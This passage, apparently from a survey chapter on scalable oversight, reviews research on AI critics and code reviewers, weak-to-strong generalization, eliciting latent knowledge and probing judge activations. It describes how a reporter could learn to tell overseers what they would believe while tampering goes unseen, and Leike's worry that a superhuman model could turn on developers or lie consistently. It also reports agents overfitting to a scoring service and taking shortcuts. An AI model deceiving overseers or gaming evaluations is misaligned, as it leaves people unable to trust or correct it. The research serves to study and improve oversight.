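Each round of the search begins by forcing a quotation, so the search can't return an empty review, even for a perfect program. An ordinary prompt that asks for problems can have much the same effect. Suppose one program in five has a serious bug, and a critic writes a complaint about 95 per cent of the buggy programs and 90 per cent of the sound ones. A complaint then raises the chance that a program is buggy only from 20 to 21 per cent. If a second check upholds 70 per cent of the complaints about buggy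 programs and 10 per cent of those about sound ones, a program with an upheld complaint has a 65 per cent chance of being buggy. But about a third of the buggy programs then have no upheld complaint against them.

Recent models can be even less selective than the critic in this example. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, short reports with either valid or impossible statistics and asked for a statistical review. Every model criticised every valid report. Because the presence of a critique therefore didn't help to tell flawed reports from valid ones, the researchers counted only critiques that named the specific flaw. One flawed report gave a margin of error far too narrow for a survey of its size, and the models identified this between 95 and 100 per cent of the time. Another gave a p-value lower than the test could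 produce, and no model identified this more than 23 per cent of the time. All six criticised that report, so counting any critique as a success would have given them perfect scores on it.

Telling a model what to look for was of limited help. In a second experiment, models had to estimate a quantity from several conflicting sources, one of which gave impossible statistics. A checklist of the exact checks to run made Claude Sonnet 4.5 rely less on that source, but also much less on the same source when its statistics were valid. Pradhan and Goley describe the general result as blanket scepticism, though their results for Opus 4.5 are more encouraging. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the source) to 1 (adopting its estimate), a plain instruction to verify the statistics lowered its reliance on the source from 0.67 to 0.43 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.68 to 0.63 when they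 were valid.

### Rewarding critics for better revisions

One way to discourage empty criticism is to reward a critique only if it leads to a better answer. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried this on mathematics problems. An actor model wrote a solution, a critic model criticised it, and the actor revised the solution. The critic's reward depended on whether the revision was correct.

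Rewarding critics for the actor's revisions taught them to influence the actor but not to tell right answers from wrong ones. When any correct revision earned the full reward, the critic became too conservative, spoiling fewer right answers but fixing few wrong ones. The researchers then gave a reward of 1.0 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. That critic became too aggressive, fixing more wrong answers but failing to stop the actor from abandoning right ones. In both cases, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer and worse at judging the other.

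A small calculation suggests why. Assume that a complaint leads the actor to fix a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and to spoil a right one 30 per cent of the time, and that without a complaint the answer stays as it is. If p is the critic's estimate that the answer is right, complaining pays under the first reward when

0.1 × (1 − p) > 0.3 × p

which means when p is below 25 per cent. The critic should therefore approve many answers that it believes are probably wrong. Under the second reward, spoiling a right answer costs only 0.2, so the right-hand side becomes 0.06 × p and the threshold rises to 62.5 per cent. The critic should now complain about some answers that it believes are probably right. In neither case does the best policy for the critic match an honest verdict.

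Xi and colleagues fixed this by training the critic in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it only for correct verdicts on the original answer. In the second, they rewarded it for correct revisions, with a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty meant to keep it close to the first-stage critic. On the MATH problems, with Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting critic judged 85.2 per cent of answers correctly, against 71.4 per cent for the better of two critics trained on revisions alone. The actor's accuracy was 58.4 per cent after revision with the new critic, 53.9 per cent with that rival critic and 45.7 per cent with no critic.

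The method requires the right answers during training, so it can't be used unchanged on work that nobody can grade. Like other rewards for correct verdicts, its reward also doesn't depend on whether the flaw named in a critique is real. A false complaint can earn the full reward if the actor happens to find the actual mistake.

### Reviewers in everyday use

AI code reviewers now comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. OpenAI built one into Codex, its coding system. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for deployment. The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, which helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. They also chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer bad comments, on the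 grounds that programmers stop using a noisy tool. They want comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the bug would take an hour to fix later, the comment is worth posting when it has more than a 21 per cent chance of being right. If the bug would take only 6 minutes to fix, the chance must exceed 94 per cent. So a true but trivial comment can do more harm than good. Applying this rule also requires estimating how likely the comment is to be right, so even a reviewer that only writes critiques needs something like a score to decide which comments to post.

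For training, Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance. An automated check that supplies rewards should catch as many errors as possible, and it can be oversensitive because no programmer has to read its false alarms. They warn against using one verifier for both purposes, since a model that learns to pass an oversensitive check may write overcautious code.

Other companies also filter what their reviewers write. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a group of agents that look for bugs and try to verify them before anything reaches the programmer. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot makes no comment in 29 per cent of reviews. Better systems can ease the trade-off. Cursor reports that between July 2025 and January 2026 its reviewer, Bugbot, went from flagging 0.4 bugs per run to 0.7, while the share that programmers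 resolved rose from 52 to over 70 per cent.

These are the companies' own figures, and they measure how programmers responded to comments, which is only loosely related to whether the comments were right. Anthropic says that engineers mark less than 1 per cent of findings as incorrect, but an engineer may ignore a false finding without marking it. OpenAI reports that programmers change their code in response to 52.7 per cent of comments. The rest could include false alarms, trivial points and real problems that the programmer chose not to fix.

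Two comparisons of the same products show how much depends on the definition of a resolved comment. *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao) presents Cursor's own ranking, in which a language model judged whether the code's author had addressed each comment by the time the change was merged. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments on open-source Python projects and counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked the discussion as resolved.

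| Reviewer | Addressed before merging (Zhao) | Marked as resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 78.1% | 67.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.7% | 72.9% |
| Codex | 45.1% | 54.8% |

Copilot trails Cursor by 31 points on one measure and leads it by 6 on the other. The two studies also used different samples, so neither ranking is safe to rely on. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) explains part of the difficulty by separating three events that such figures can treat as one: a programmer applies a suggested edit, someone closes the discussion, and the problem is fixed.

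Treating every unresolved comment as a false alarm, as Zhao does, is equally risky. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. In 112, the developer said the code was meant to work that way, often for reasons the reviewer couldn't have known. Only 67 involved an incorrect suggestion. However, this sample includes only comments that someone replied to, and most unresolved comments got no reply. The strongest predictor of resolution was whether the comment included a ready-made code change. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, likewise found that concise comments with code snippets were more likely to lead to changes. Programmers may act on such comments because they are more often right, or because they take less effort to accept.

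Weak evidence suggests that review bots work less well without people. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 45.2 per cent of pull requests reviewed only by bots, against 68.4 per cent of those reviewed only by people. In 60.2 per cent of the abandoned bot-reviewed requests, fewer than a third of the comments raised anything important, as judged largely by keywords. They think this noise is a substantial cause of the abandonment. But they didn't measure the comments on bot-reviewed requests that were merged, which may have been just as noisy. People may also leave a request to the bots because they have already lost interest in it.

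All these figures cover the comments that reviewers made, not the bugs they missed. In the developer survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the most common complaint was that AI comments were incomplete, which 54 per cent said happened at least half the time. Missed bugs are a particular concern when one model both writes and reviews the code, as Codex does. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often authors act on comments, which is 46 per cent for changes written by Codex and 53 per cent for those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues regard these rates as similar enough to be reassuring. But if the writer and the reviewer share a blind spot, the reviewer doesn't comment on the bug, so neither rate reflects it. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

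## Trusting a judge to generalise: weak labels against weak critiques

Much of the case for critiques rests on the mistakes people make when they label a model's work without help, but those mistakes may matter less than they seem to. A model that can write a complicated program has probably learned what separates working programs from broken ones, so the labels only have to train it to report that difference. A judge trained on mediocre labels could then become more accurate than the people who supplied them, and its score would be more useful than any critique those people are able to check.

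### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise a model more capable than themselves. Since they had no such model, they let a small model stand in for the person and a large one for the superhuman system. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
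2. They trained a large model, the student, on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, meant to represent everything the large model knows about the task.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is how far the student got from the teacher's level towards the ceiling:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

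If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student is right 75 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 90 per cent, the PGR is 15/30, or half the gap. A student only as accurate as its teacher has a PGR of 0. Because the measure is relative, a poor judge can still have a high PGR. With the same teacher and a ceiling of 64 per cent, a student that is right 63 per cent of the time would recover three quarters of the gap and still be wrong more than a third of the time.

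The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as classifying sentiment or making ethical judgements, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the median recovery was about 25 per cent. Changing the training objective to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised the median to nearly 80 per cent.

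On chess puzzles, students only slightly stronger than their teacher could recover more than 40 per cent of the gap, but students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing. For a given teacher, larger students recovered less. Training in stages helped, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one.

The weakest results came from reward modelling, the task closest to the question of whether scores are enough. The student had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred, and it usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. Training it first on the text of the responses, without the preferences, added another 10 to 20 points. To reach 30 or 40 per cent, the researchers also had to stop training when accuracy on the correct labels peaked, which a developer without those labels couldn't do. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human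 feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models without improvements. They never trained an assistant against these reward models, so the study doesn't show whether such judges stay accurate under that optimisation.

### Why the student doesn't simply copy

The training rewards the student for agreeing with its teacher, so the student can outperform the teacher only by imitating it imperfectly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that the student must not become too good at predicting the teacher's labels, because it could predict them better by also learning the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues would expect a student with unlimited data to copy its teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. They saw signs of this in reward modelling, where students with much weaker teachers improved at first, then got worse before finishing their first pass through the data.

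More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. Researchers are still working out why. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that existing theories assume a student with more capacity than its teacher, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, or training that stops before the student has absorbed the errors. If early stopping is the explanation, the benefit depends on when the developer stops training, and the developer would need correct labels to identify the best moment.

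A student may also find human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's, because language models practise predicting what people will think when they train on human writing. Burns and colleagues list this as one reason their experiment may be too optimistic. Another is that the training text probably included people discussing similar questions correctly, whereas a superhuman model's most important knowledge might appear nowhere in human writing.

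### Better labels, or none

Some later work tries to remove the teacher's mistakes before training the student. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal state to predict which of its labels are right. In tests of knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the filtered labels matched, and sometimes beat, students trained on correct labels. But the predictor presumably has to learn from cases where someone knows the right label. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) focuses on whether the strong model can already answer correctly. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports a failure in which GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't learn any mathematical reasoning from weak models.

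The most striking recent result did away with the teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label the data itself. Their program starts from a few random labels and searches for a set that maximises

α × (sum of the log probability of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part favours labels that all seem to follow one concept the model understands. On its own it would also favour marking everything "true", which is perfectly predictable, so the second part penalises contradictions such as two different answers to one question both being right.

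Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for judging truthfulness and school mathematics, and better than training on crowdsourced labels for judging helpfulness. The method was 80 per cent accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with about 60 per cent for people. The researchers also trained a reward model this way and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

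This is a strong result for scores alone, and it includes the optimisation step missing from the OpenAI study. However, the researchers compared the assistants using Claude 4 Opus's reward model, so they could have missed mistakes that both reward models share. The method also needs a concept that is already natural to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains both the success and the failure by proposing that the missing supervision comes from pretraining. A developer who wants a judge to apply a standard that pretraining did not supply still has to convey it.

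### The guarded diamond

Even a natural concept can be the wrong one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system operates the machinery that guards a diamond. The system considers many plans and predicts what the security camera would show after each one. People rate the predicted footage, and the system learns to choose plans whose footage they would rate highly.

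A plan too complicated for anyone to follow might let a thief take the diamond while a doctored camera still shows it in place. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. The developer therefore adds a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The developer trains the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

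Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into an answer. The human simulator infers what a person watching the footage would believe and outputs that.

| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator | Cases like this in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
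| A thief took it in plain view | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief took it and the tampering fooled everyone | "No" | "Yes" | No |

The two reporters give identical answers throughout training, so the training data can't favour the honest one. The developer can't fix this by adding cases of the third kind, because the people labelling them would answer "yes". If people also make mistakes on the easier cases, the data favour the wrong reporter. For example, if 5 per cent of the labels are wrong because the labellers believed something false, the direct translator loses marks on those cases while a perfect human simulator loses none.

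The same problem applies to a judge of code. If reviewers label programs by whether they look secure, a judge trained on those labels can learn either to recognise security or to predict what reviewers think is secure. A high score means something different in each case, and the judge's results on programs that reviewers understand won't show which it has learned.

Christiano and colleagues are looking for a method that works even in the worst case, and they don't claim to know which reporter ordinary training would find. The later experiments give some reason for hope. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, and the model that labelled its own data did well on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where a model that imitated popular belief should have failed. But experts know the answers to those questions and have written them down, while no one knows the answer in the vault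 example.

The Alignment Research Center, which published their work, later offered prizes for solutions. One proposal, which received an honourable mention in the center's *ELK prize results*, imagines two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening.

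### Whether critiques escape the problem

Critiques solve part of the problem. If a critic writes that the last hour of footage repeats the hour before, a guard can compare the two. The finding is equally useful whether the critic was reporting tampering it had detected or predicting what a guard would accept. But if the critic has learned only to produce complaints that people would accept, nothing in its training would lead it to mention tampering they couldn't confirm. The guard then receives no critique, just as he would if the diamond were safe. This is worse than a CD gap, in which the score reflects the flaw that the critique leaves out, because here a score trained on human labels would miss the theft too.

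Christiano and colleagues consider a more ambitious form of help, in which AI assistants trained through methods such as debate teach people as much as possible about how the vault works. People could then label harder cases correctly, which would expose a reporter that imitates uninformed people. But the reporter could imitate the better-informed people instead. This would be harmless if the assistants could explain everything the predictor had learned, but explaining may take far more computation than predicting. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need much less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Tampering that depended on knowledge the assistants could not explain would get past both the labels and the critiques.

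They set a high standard by asking for a solution that adds only a little to the cost of training and works however the predictor reasons. A developer could reasonably use critiques that fall short of this standard. Each fact a critique helps people confirm leaves fewer ways to fool them, even if some always remain.

### A weak model as critic

People who can't judge an answer may still give useful advice about it. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with models in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, using a weak model as a critic of a strong one instead of as a labeller. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments, and the strong model revises. The critic might suggest checking a boundary case without knowing what the check will show.

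Before training anything, the researchers tried this with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and a critic about a quarter of its size. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. In another test, on 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that could solve only 40 per cent by itself raised a stronger model's accuracy from 71.7 to 75.0 per cent, a gain of two problems.

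To test whether the critiques' content mattered, the researchers also reused a single critique for all sixteen of Phi-4's answers to a question. Where possible, they used a "best" critique, which had previously led the model to correct a wrong answer, and a "worst" critique, which had led it to change a right answer to a wrong one. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of the sixteen final answers was right.

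| Critiques given to the strong model | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A separate critique for each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One "best" critique for all | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| One random critique for all | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| One "worst" critique for all | 83.3% | 88.0% |

The quality of the critique clearly mattered on the science questions. On IFEval, even the worst critiques raised scores by 10 points compared with no critique, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having a second try. The researchers didn't test revision without a critique, so we can't tell how large that effect was.

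They then trained the strong model to do without the critic, using a method called on-policy critique distillation:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticises each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer using the critique. The program keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
3. A frozen copy of the strong model, the teacher, receives the question and the critique. The student is the same model without the critique. At each word of the original answer, both give probabilities for the next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
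4. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The penalty at each step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the student gives "therefore" a probability of 0.8 and "unless" 0.2, while the teacher, which has read a critique about a missing condition, gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The penalty is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.6) = 0.33

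and it falls to zero when the two agree. The student thus learns to write as if it had already received the advice. It also gets a signal at every word, which a single score for the whole answer doesn't provide.

Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent and was still at that level when training ended. On 121 held-out science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2 per cent to a peak of 42.7, then fell to 39.3 by the last round. The researchers report the peak, but a developer would need the right answers to know when to stop training.

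The paper's results don't show that critiques work better than labels, though it argues that critiques demand less of a weak supervisor. Jin and colleagues compared the trained model with its earlier version, not with a student trained on the weak model's labels. As with Critique-RL, training also requires a way to tell whether the revised answer is correct, and nobody confirms that the flaw a critique describes is real. A developer who can check answers could use that check to train the model directly, without a critic.

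The critics were also models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. Still, the results make it plausible that someone who couldn't solve a problem could improve a stronger model's answer to it. Overseeing the model is harder. A guard could tell the SmartVault system to consider whether anyone might tamper with the camera, and the system might produce a better plan. But to decide whether that advice had helped, the guard would have to know whether the diamond was still there, and he would check by looking at the camera, which might have been tampered with.

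In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on pairs of chat responses. One method trained the strong model on weak labels. Another reversed the critic's role, training the strong model to write critiques that would help the weak model judge. The best of the four recovered only 23 per cent of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 97 per cent in five days, often by using the strong model's own predictions or internal state to decide which weak labels to trust.

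That figure overstates how well the methods work, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that scored them against the correct labels. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. On separate mathematics and coding tasks, the agents also found shortcuts that used neither the weak labels nor the strong model's knowledge. For instance, they noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often the right one.

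### Using both

Jan Leike, a co-author of the original OpenAI study, expects developers to combine the two approaches. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he suggests having people compare answers with the help of AI critiques, then training the strongest available model on their choices as a reward model. The critiques improve the labels, and the reward model generalises from those labels to cases that people can't judge even with help. A developer could also keep the methods separate and use one to check the other, for example by training a model against a generalising judge and then having people use an AI critic to look for faults in the model's answers.

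Leike doesn't want to rely on generalisation alone. He writes that it requires a "leap of faith" on tasks that nobody can evaluate, and that a superhuman model would probably understand when people were taking that leap. If such a model were going to turn against its developers, that would be a natural time to do it. He also noted that nobody on the project had yet studied how well a reward model trained this way holds up under optimisation, although many of his combinations involve training one.

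Leike's alternative is to collect many checks on the same claim. A model's answer should agree with its own critique of that answer, with its replies to rephrased versions of the question, and with what researchers find in its internal workings. Each added check makes a lie harder to keep up, though he accepts that a model that passed them all might still be "an incredibly consistent liar". The human simulator would be especially hard to catch this way, because it reports what a person would believe about the vault, and those beliefs are fairly consistent too. Its answers and critiques could all agree that the diamond was safe, and only a check on the predictor's internal state would have much chance of revealing the theft.

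## Reading a judge's internal activations instead of its words

A judge's verdict can leave out much of what the model computed to reach it. Researchers can instead train a small classifier, called a probe, on the judge's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. Some probes are far more accurate than the judge's own verdicts, so a judge's activations may contain information that would support a better verdict than the one it gives. But a probe needs labelled examples to train on, and it returns another number with no claim for a person to check.

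### How a probe works

For each position in a text, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers. To probe a judge of code, researchers would show it many programs, record the list at the point where it is about to answer, and pair each list with a trusted label, "flawed" or "sound". They would then look for weights that predict the labels. If h is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant, the usual formula is

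P(flawed) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose h has only two numbers, 0.5 and 2.0, where a real list has thousands. With weights of −1 and 1.2 and a constant of −0.3, the sum is 1.6 and the probability is 0.83. The judge's own weights stay the same throughout, and researchers test the probe on examples that it didn't learn from.

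Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that a model's yes/no score, its preference for "Yes" over "No", is a weighted sum of the activations in its last layer. The raw score is therefore a kind of probe whose weights came from the model's general training, but a trained probe has weights fitted to one task and can read any layer.

An accurate probe proves less than it seems to. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims:

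- Information is decodable if a probe can predict the right verdict from the activations.
- Activations have causal influence if changing them changes the judge's verdict.
- The judge used the information if it relied on it to reach its own verdict.

A judge reading the session function might represent that the fourth line deletes from the list during the loop, just from tracking what the code does. A probe could use that representation to flag the bug even if the judge's verdict depended only on the tidy layout.

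Games offer a clearer example, because researchers can calculate what a player should do with a given piece of information. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), models played matrix games, a form of poker and a game about finding an impostor. In four of five tests, probes predicted hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models did when asked. The models also made poor use of the information in their activations, since playing optimally on the probes' predictions would have improved their results in about 95 per cent of games.

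### Judges that prefer the worse answer

Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for unused information in 64 open-weight models with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters. Their hardest test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of paired answers in which the worse answer looks better, for instance by being longer or more polished. Fifty judges chose between the answers in each pair. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

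The judges agreed with the human labels 45.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, although the median judge scored 89 per cent on LLMBar's easier pairs. Probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6 per cent.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether the probes had only learned to prefer short answers, since always picking the shorter answer is right on 79.9 per cent of these pairs. They removed from the activations whatever a linear formula could predict from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. The probes' accuracy fell to 68.6 per cent. Probes trained on shuffled labels got 50.7 per cent, so the remaining accuracy wasn't an artefact of the method. In a separate check on pairs balanced for length, the probes scored 68.4 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the verdicts.

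Nearly half of the probes' original lead over chance disappeared when the researchers removed the surface features. Some of what they removed may have been real evidence of quality that varied with length, and surface cues they didn't measure may remain. Still, 68.6 per cent is a large improvement on 45.6, and it is the fairer figure to quote.

To test for causal influence, the researchers edited activations in 41 of the judges while they ran. In one experiment, they copied activations from a run with the two answers swapped into the original run, one layer at a time. The verdict typically began to change when the copied layer was a little over halfway through the network. Disabling a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, removed 33 to 54 per cent of the position bias, while disabling random heads removed about 3 per cent.

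These edits show where the verdict and its biases form, but they don't show that the information the probes found affects the verdict, because the copied activations carry everything the model represents at that point. One result suggests that it may not. When the researchers removed the direction in the activations that carried length bias, the bias went away but agreement with people didn't improve. If length bias had only been overriding good evidence the judges were already using, we might expect their verdicts to get better. Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether the judges used the information, and they avoid saying that a judge "knows" the right answer.

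### Where the advantage disappears

LLMBar's adversarial pairs are an extreme case. On seven other sets of paired answers, the probes' lead ranged from large to slightly negative. The researchers could predict the lead on each set from how well answer length alone predicted the human labels.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Judges' verdicts, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
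| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

When length is a poor predictor of the right answer, averaging the verdicts over both orders works about as well as a probe and needs no labels. As a rule of thumb, Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest training a probe only if length alone predicts at least 75 per cent of the labels. They derived this threshold from the same eight benchmarks, so a developer would need to recheck it on new data.

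They also predicted that probes wouldn't help when a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, because the judge then can't favour the longer of two answers. The probes did not help on two benchmarks of answers in Indian languages, where the correlations between their scores and people's scores were 0.017 and −0.053. But the correlations for the judges' own scores were also near zero, at −0.006 and 0.013, so the tasks may simply be too hard for these judges, or the 80 human scores per benchmark may be too few to train on. The researchers also acknowledge that Lai and colleagues found in 2025 that combining scores from several layers did improve agreement with people on single answers. The paired benchmarks are therefore better evidence than the rubric tasks that probes are of limited use.

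In a test with 256 human labels, probes raised average accuracy from 55.0 to 63.4 per cent. Using the same labels to fine-tune the judges with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, raised it to 72.4. For one larger judge, fine-tuning all the weights reached 65.9 per cent, against 75.3 for a probe, though the researchers hadn't tuned the fine-tuning procedure. A developer who has labels may therefore get better verdicts by fine-tuning the judge than by probing it, and the probe's main attraction is that it takes little compute. For the larger judge, the probe had 41 adjustable numbers, against 23.6 billion for full fine-tuning.

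### The right ranking with the wrong threshold

A probe can also be more accurate than a verdict because the verdict leaves out information that the score contains. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single edit had made the rest invalid. The model answered "Yes" every time, so it was right 50.0 per cent of the time. A probe on the same trials was right 89.8 per cent of the time when tested on forms of argument that it hadn't seen in training.

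Most of the information was in the model's yes/no score, so we can't conclude that the model was hiding its judgement. The score ranked a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 88.7 per cent of the time (a measure called AUROC), compared with 96.4 per cent for the probe and 50 per cent for chance. The model's scores were mostly in the right order, but all of them were above the threshold for answering "Yes".

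Moving that threshold recovered most of the lost accuracy. The best threshold corresponds to requiring a yes/no ratio of about 0.95 instead of 0.5, and it raised accuracy to 81.0 per cent. Splitting the scores at their median worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid. The probe's remaining lead in ranking also shrank in larger models, from 7.6 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.0 at 4 billion and 0.8 at 8 billion.

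On LLMBar the score ranked the answers badly, so a bad threshold can't explain the failure. Averaging over both answer orders would cancel a fixed tendency to choose the first answer, and the judges still did worse than chance. They also tended to be more confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones. Recalibrating the score is enough on the logic task, where it ranked the answers well and only the cutoff was wrong, but it wouldn't fix the ranking on LLMBar.

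Villuri and colleagues also checked how much of the probe's success came from logic. A probe that read activations from the conclusion alone, without the premises, still ranked 81.7 per cent of pairs correctly, perhaps because an inserted "not" often makes a sentence sound odd. When the invalid conclusion used the valid one's words with the roles swapped, the conclusion-only probe fell to 59.2 per cent, while the probe with access to the premises stayed at 91.5 per cent. So the model seems to have compared the conclusions with the premises, but the 89.8 per cent figure overstates how much it did so.

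Probe results on open-ended answers need even more caution. When models wrote the conclusions themselves, a classifier using only ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, did as well as the probes or better. With careful labels for the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, the classifier's AUROC was 94.7 per cent and the probe's was 81.8 per cent. These models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can spot without looking inside the model.

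### Choosing which answers to review

A reviewer with little time needs to see the worst answers first. Gulati and Wunder compared probes with the yes/no score in three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model solved mathematics problems and then judged its own solutions. They asked how many errors a reviewer would catch by reading only the 5 per cent of answers with the lowest scores.

Gemma 3 12B got 80 of 1,319 school mathematics problems wrong. A reviewer who used the probe to choose 66 answers to check would have found 39 of those errors, compared with 21 using the yes/no score. Of the unchecked answers, 3.3 per cent would then be wrong instead of 4.7. The probe also caught more errors in the other five combinations of model and dataset, but its advantage was only 1.3 to 10.7 percentage points. When the reviewer could check 20 per cent of the school problems, the difference was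 no longer clear for two of the three models.

Average measures such as AUROC can hide this kind of benefit because they give the first few answers a reviewer checks no more weight than answers the reviewer never reaches. For Qwen2.5 7B on the school problems, the probe and the yes/no score ranked answers about equally well overall, but the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when 5 per cent of answers were reviewed.

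The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on thousands of correctly labelled answers, while the yes/no score used none. Gulati and Wunder say a fairer test would use the same labels to train a classifier on the score and other visible information. The probes also transferred poorly between problem sets. When trained on the school problems and tested on the harder MATH set, or the reverse, they ranked answers worse than the plain yes/no score in five of six cases. The researchers had also changed the models' numerical precision and the permitted length of replies, so the new problems may not be the only cause. Mukherjee and Sitaram found the same problem with paired answers, where a probe lost 29 points when moved from LLMBar to RewardBench 2.

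### Errors corrected without comment

All of these comparisons involve short verdicts, which have no room for detail. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that a full page of reasoning can also leave out something important. They inserted a mistake such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the working that a reasoning model writes out before its final answer, then let the model continue. In one case, the mistake carried through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer of $18 without mentioning any correction.

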